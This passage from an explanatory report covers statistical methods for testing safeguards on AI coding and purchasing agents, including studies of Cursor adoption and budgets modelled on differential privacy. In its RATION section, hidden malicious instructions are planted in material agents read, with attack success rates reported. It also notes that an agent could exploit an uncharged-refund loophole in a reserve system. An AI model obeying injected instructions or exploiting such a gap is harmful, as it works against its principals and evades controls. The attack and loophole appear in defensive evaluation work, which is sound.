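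The number of changes can mislead too, because an agent that must wait for approval may bundle several edits into one change. A list of tasks drawn up in advance is a safer measure of work. The company can then compare the level just after the safeguard starts, the slope per task, and the level after a fixed number of tasks. It should report the last of these for several numbers of tasks, because a safeguard that starts at a worse level but has a lower slope will look worse after a few tasks and better after many.

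A safeguard can change the starting level without changing the slope, as the anti-slop prompt did in SlopCodeBench. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of AI use in open-source projects, uses a model with separate coefficients for the trend before adoption, the immediate jump and the trend afterwards. For the earlier example of a safeguard that came with a one-off cleanup, such a model would give a jump of −6 and a slope of 1 a week both before and after.

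Dividing harm by the size of the program can also make harm appear to fall when the total has not. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects that had started using coding agents with 77 similar ones that had not. They counted design flaws such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. Adoption had no detectable effect on the number of flaws (+1.1 percent), but the amount of code grew by 12.8 percent, so flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7 percent. Larsen and Moghaddam recommend reporting the count and the program's size separately.

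### Why to randomise whole repositories

Even a clear change in slope could have another cause, such as a new model version released in the same month. Assigning the safeguard at random makes other causes affect the groups with and without it about equally.

Randomising single changes is a poor way to test a safeguard, even though there are many of them, because changes to the same repository affect each other. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent must search for existing functions before each change. An unchecked change adds a second date function. The next change is checked, and the agent finds both functions and merges them, which removes harm that the unchecked change had added. If nobody merges them, later agents may copy the duplicate whether or not their own changes are checked. The repository has a single level of accumulated harm, which nobody can divide between the checked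 and unchecked changes.

The same happens in a ledger when a checked entry uses a wrong balance left by an unchecked one. The company should therefore assign whole repositories or ledgers. If several repositories share a library or a team of reviewers, it should assign them together.

When agents work without people, researchers can make a closer comparison by copying a repository and running the same tasks on both copies, one with the safeguard and one without. SWE-Maintain similarly gave agents the same task from two histories. This method removes differences between repositories, but it doesn't show how maintainers would respond to the safeguard.

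### The cost in sample size

Changes in one repository tend to resemble each other because they share a design, a programming language and reviewers. The *intraclass correlation*, written *ρ*, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if changes in the same repository are no more alike than changes in different ones, and 1 if they are identical. If each of *m* changes has variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *ρ*, their average has variance

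(*σ*²/*m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

The second factor is the *design effect*, which is how many times larger the correlation makes the variance. With 50 changes per repository and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. A trial with 20 repositories and 1,000 changes then carries as much information as about 93 independent changes (1,000/10.8).

Collecting more changes from the same repositories hardly helps. With 100 changes from each of 20 repositories, the design effect rises to 20.8, so the 2,000 changes are worth about 96 independent ones. Spreading 2,000 changes over 40 repositories makes them worth about 185. Changes from one repository are never worth more than 1/*ρ* independent ones, which is five here.

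Repeated readings of the same program can be far more alike. Larsen and Moghaddam report an intraclass correlation of 0.979 for their monthly measurements. They had 1,811 readings, an average of 12 per project, which gives a design effect of about 11.8. The readings therefore provide about as much information as 154 independent ones, barely more than the number of projects.

Such a high correlation also helps, because it makes each repository a good baseline for itself. The difference between two readings of the same repository has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*). When *ρ* is 0.979, that is only about 4 percent of the variance of a single reading. A trial should therefore measure every repository before the safeguard starts and compare the changes in level. The gain shrinks over long trials because readings taken far apart are usually less correlated.

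Once each repository supplies one slope, the number needed in each group is roughly

15.7 × *s*²/*d*²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the slopes and *d* is the difference to detect. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. To detect a halving of the average slope, the company needs 16 repositories per group if the standard deviation is half the average, and 63 if it equals the average. Many companies do not have that many repositories.

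### What happened when projects adopted Cursor

Much of the evidence from real repositories comes instead from projects that chose their own tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied public GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers dated each project's adoption from the first commit of a file containing instructions for Cursor's AI. They found 806 repositories with at least ten stars, most of which had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

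To find comparable projects, the researchers estimated how likely each repository was to adopt Cursor, based on its age, its activity in each of the previous six months and its earlier history. They matched each adopter with the three non-adopters in the same programming language that had the closest estimates. The control group had 1,380 repositories, fewer than three per adopter, because some non-adopters matched several adopters.

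The study used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how much the two groups changed. Suppose average warnings rose from 200 to 312 among adopters and by 20 percent, from 180 to 216, among controls. If the adopters' warnings had also risen by 20 percent, they would have reached 240. The actual figure of 312 is 30 percent higher, and that difference is the estimated effect of adoption. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without Cursor the adopters would have changed as the controls did.

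Projects adopted Cursor in different months, so a careless analysis could use earlier adopters as controls for later ones. He and colleagues avoided this by fitting a model only to months in which a repository had not adopted Cursor:

log(outcome) = repository effect + month effect + effects of size, age and activity.

They then used the model to predict each adopter's later months and averaged the gap between the real and predicted values.

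In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted. The gain shrank in the second month and then disappeared. Static-analysis warnings rose by 30 percent on average and complexity by about 42 percent, and both remained high through the six months plotted. The 7 percent rise in duplicated lines was not statistically significant.

Lines added are counted month by month, whereas warnings and complexity are measured for the whole program at a given time. A short burst of work can therefore leave a lasting rise in warnings, because code from the first two months stays in the program after the pace returns to normal. If warnings remain 30 percent higher, that doesn't mean harm is still building up faster than before. For the same reason, Larsen and Moghaddam's comparison of the 30 percent rise in warnings with a 28.6 percent rise in lines added is weak evidence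 for their conclusion that quality per line fell.

He et al. also fitted a model that accounts for the program's size, the lines added and the previous month's level of warnings or complexity. In that model, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9 percent. The projects seem to have had more warnings mainly because they had more code. The 9 percent is not directly comparable with the 41 percent, because adjusting for the previous month's complexity excludes most of what Cursor had already added.

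In a related model, projects added less code in the month after their complexity or warnings had risen. This is some evidence that these indicators reflect real harm, which the experiments on individual tasks mostly did not show. But a team may also add fewer lines because it is cleaning up its code.

### How well the Cursor result holds up

Researchers can't observe what the adopters would have done without Cursor, but they can check whether the groups were already diverging. He and colleagues found no statistically significant gap in any of the five outcomes between six and two months before adoption. This supports the assumption of parallel trends but doesn't prove it. For example, a team about to start a large rewrite might have adopted Cursor for that purpose, and its code would have become more complex anyway.

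The matching was also imperfect. At adoption, the Cursor projects were 496 days old on average and had 1,057 stars, compared with 681 days and 335 stars for the controls. But the increases in warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also wrote most of the code. The increases were smaller but still present in months with at least ten commits, so they do not just reflect projects becoming inactive.

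Another statistical method, Callaway–Sant'Anna, gave a different answer. It analyses each month's adopters separately and then averages the results. These are the estimates from both methods, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Main method | Callaway–Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% (4 to 58) | +54% (14 to 108) |
| Warnings | +30% (18 to 44) | −10% (−30 to 14) |
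| Complexity | +42% (27 to 57) | −4% (−23 to 20) |

He and colleagues suggest that the second method found no increase because many monthly groups were small, which makes its estimates noisy. Noise alone is not a convincing explanation, because the two methods' intervals do not overlap for either warnings or complexity. The methods also differ in that the main one adjusts for each project's current size and activity, while the second adjusts only for values from before adoption. Cursor itself can change a project's size, so adjusting for current size may distort the result. He and colleagues say that theory gives no clear guidance here and advise caution about the findings on quality.

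In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the main method to 518 projects that began accepting pull requests from autonomous agents, mostly in mid-2025. Warnings rose by about 18 percent and complexity by about 39 percent. These results are similar to the Cursor study's, but both studies used the same method, so the similarity does not settle the disagreement between methods. In projects that had already used AI editors, complexity was already elevated two months before the first agent pull request. This casts doubt on the parallel-trends assumption, and Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning.

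Both studies measure the adoption of tools from 2024 and 2025, whose models have since been replaced by better ones. Neither tests a safeguard. The researchers in the Cursor study found projects by looking for instruction files, so every project had one, and the study can't show whether such files help.

### Projects with written instructions for agents

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a safeguard. It divided the projects from the study of autonomous agents by whether the repository contained instructions or settings for AI tools, such as coding rules. Its main comparison covers projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool.

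| Change after adopting agents | No instructions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

Projects with instructions added more code than projects without them, so a slower pace of work does not explain their smaller rise in complexity. But this difference in complexity could easily be due to chance. If the two groups are treated as independent, it is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and statistical significance normally requires about twice the standard error.

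The timing is a more serious problem. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified the projects as they stood at the end of the study, in November 2025. Only 3.8 percent of those with instructions had committed their first instruction file before the month they adopted agents. Careful teams may have been more likely to write instructions and to keep their code simple. Teams may also have added instructions because quality was falling, which would make the files look less useful than they are. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis to test.

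A randomised test would take little work. In the companies that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied, 74 percent of these files never changed after the first commit. A company could write one standard file, add it to a random half of its repositories before agents start work there, and compare how much harm had accumulated in each half after the same number of tasks.

### Charging every action to a budget

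Instructions and reviews are meant to reduce the harm each action adds. A safeguard can also cap the total by adding up the harm from every action and stopping the agent when the sum reaches a set limit. Differential privacy, a mathematical method for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual, has used similar limits, called privacy budgets, for years.

Suppose a company lets researchers ask how many of its employees have a certain illness, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 14 to each answer. One answer reveals almost nothing about any particular employee, so no single query is a breach. But a researcher who asks 100 times and averages the answers has a typical error of only 1.4. If the researcher does the same for a group that leaves out one employee, the difference between the two averages begins to reveal whether that person is ill.

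Differential privacy assigns each query a privacy loss, *ε*. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^*ε*. The noise in the example can give *ε* = 0.1, a factor of about 1.1. When someone asks several questions, the factors multiply, so the losses add. A hundred queries at 0.1 total 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and guarantees almost no privacy. A system that limits the total to 1 would refuse the eleventh query.

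Simple addition assumes the worst on every query. In fact the noise sometimes makes an answer more revealing and sometimes less, so the losses partly cancel out, as errors do when a computer rounds to the nearest digit. The *advanced composition* bound takes account of this. For *k* queries, apart from a failure probability *δ*, the total cost is at most

*ε*√(2*k* ln(1/*δ*)) + *kε*(e^*ε* − 1).

With 100 queries at 0.1 each and *δ* = 0.00001, this is 4.80 + 1.05, or about 5.9, compared with 10 from simple addition. The first term, which comes from the random variation, grows only with the square root of the number of queries. Below 29 queries, simple addition gives the lower figure.

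A budget for agents should normally just add up the harms, because most of them do not cancel out. Every unnecessary date function adds to the work of changing the date format, just as every truncation lowered the Vancouver index. A wrong ledger entry is still an error even if another one offsets it in the net balance.

Deciding how much of the budget each action uses is also harder for agents. In differential privacy, the designer chooses the noise and can prove how much of the privacy budget each query uses. Nobody can prove how much harm a code change will do, so it has to be estimated. But harm in code or records can be repaired, unlike a published answer, which nobody can take back, so a budget for agents could add back an amount for each repair.

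### Cumulative limits tested on AI agents

Researchers proposed several budgets of this kind for AI agents in 2026. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company would tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A price alert then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. With limits only on individual agents and orders, every order passed, and losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerated amount. With 1,000 agents and the same tolerance, losses reached 48 times that amount.

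The budget counted 52 percent of each order's value as a possible loss to the company, a deliberately high estimate, and blocked any order that would push the total past the limit. Actual losses stayed within the limit in all 300 runs and averaged about half of it. Under a simpler rule that stopped all buying once observed losses reached the limit, losses grew to 2.2 times the limit when the observations arrived 50 time steps late.

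The budget blocked 86 percent of the orders in the rush, and then held up ordinary purchases until the next period. It also depended on correct charges. When the two researchers halved the charges, losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs. Losses exceeded the limit in 59 percent of runs when the event that caused the rush also made the orders harder to recover.

In the most relevant test for slowly accumulating harm, an attacker spread purchases over three periods, and the budget reset at the start of each. The budget let through 72 percent of the purchases. A budget that resets every day has the same weakness as the rollover method in accounting. Limiting accumulated harm requires a running total that carries over from one period to the next.

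*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that prices each action by its risk and subtracts the price from a reserve. If the reserve is too small to cover the price, the system substitutes a safer action, such as drafting a payment for a person to approve. In a test with three models working on a live database, the system prevented losses when the reserve was small. But it approves small payments and simple additions of data in advance and charges nothing for them, so an agent could make a thousand unnecessary $5 refunds without using any of the reserve.

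*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested cumulative limits on agents working in simulated environments. The system limits both single actions and totals within a task. Some limits, such as sending at most three emails, come from the user's request. Others, such as the usual number of tool calls, come from past tasks of the same kind. The researchers hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and added the limits one at a time. These are the results for GPT-4.1 on the AgentDyn benchmark.

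| Limits in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| User's limits on single actions | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| User's limits on totals added | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| List of permitted tools added | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Usual totals from past tasks added | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The user's limits on totals stopped more than half of the attacks that got past the limits on single actions. The totals from past tasks stopped most of the remaining few, but agents also completed fewer tasks. In a second test, on telecom tasks with GPT-5.4, the user's limits on totals lowered the success rate only from 17.2 to 14.7 percent, and the totals from past tasks made no difference.

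These limits would do little against duplicated code. The counts restart with every task, so an agent that adds one unnecessary function per task never comes near them. The usual totals also come from earlier work by the same kind of agent, so any duplicates in that work would count as normal. When an agent exceeds a limit, the system prompts it to reconsider and raises the limit by half rather than stopping it.

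None of the three tests followed the level of harm in a repository or ledger over months. A company could run a months-long trial by capping unmerged duplicates at 20 per repository in a random half of its repositories, and making agents merge some before adding more. If the cap works, the count stays at or below 20, so the count alone would not show whether the cap was worthwhile. The trial should also compare the two halves on how many tasks the agents complete, how much time people spend on merging, and how often old tests fail.
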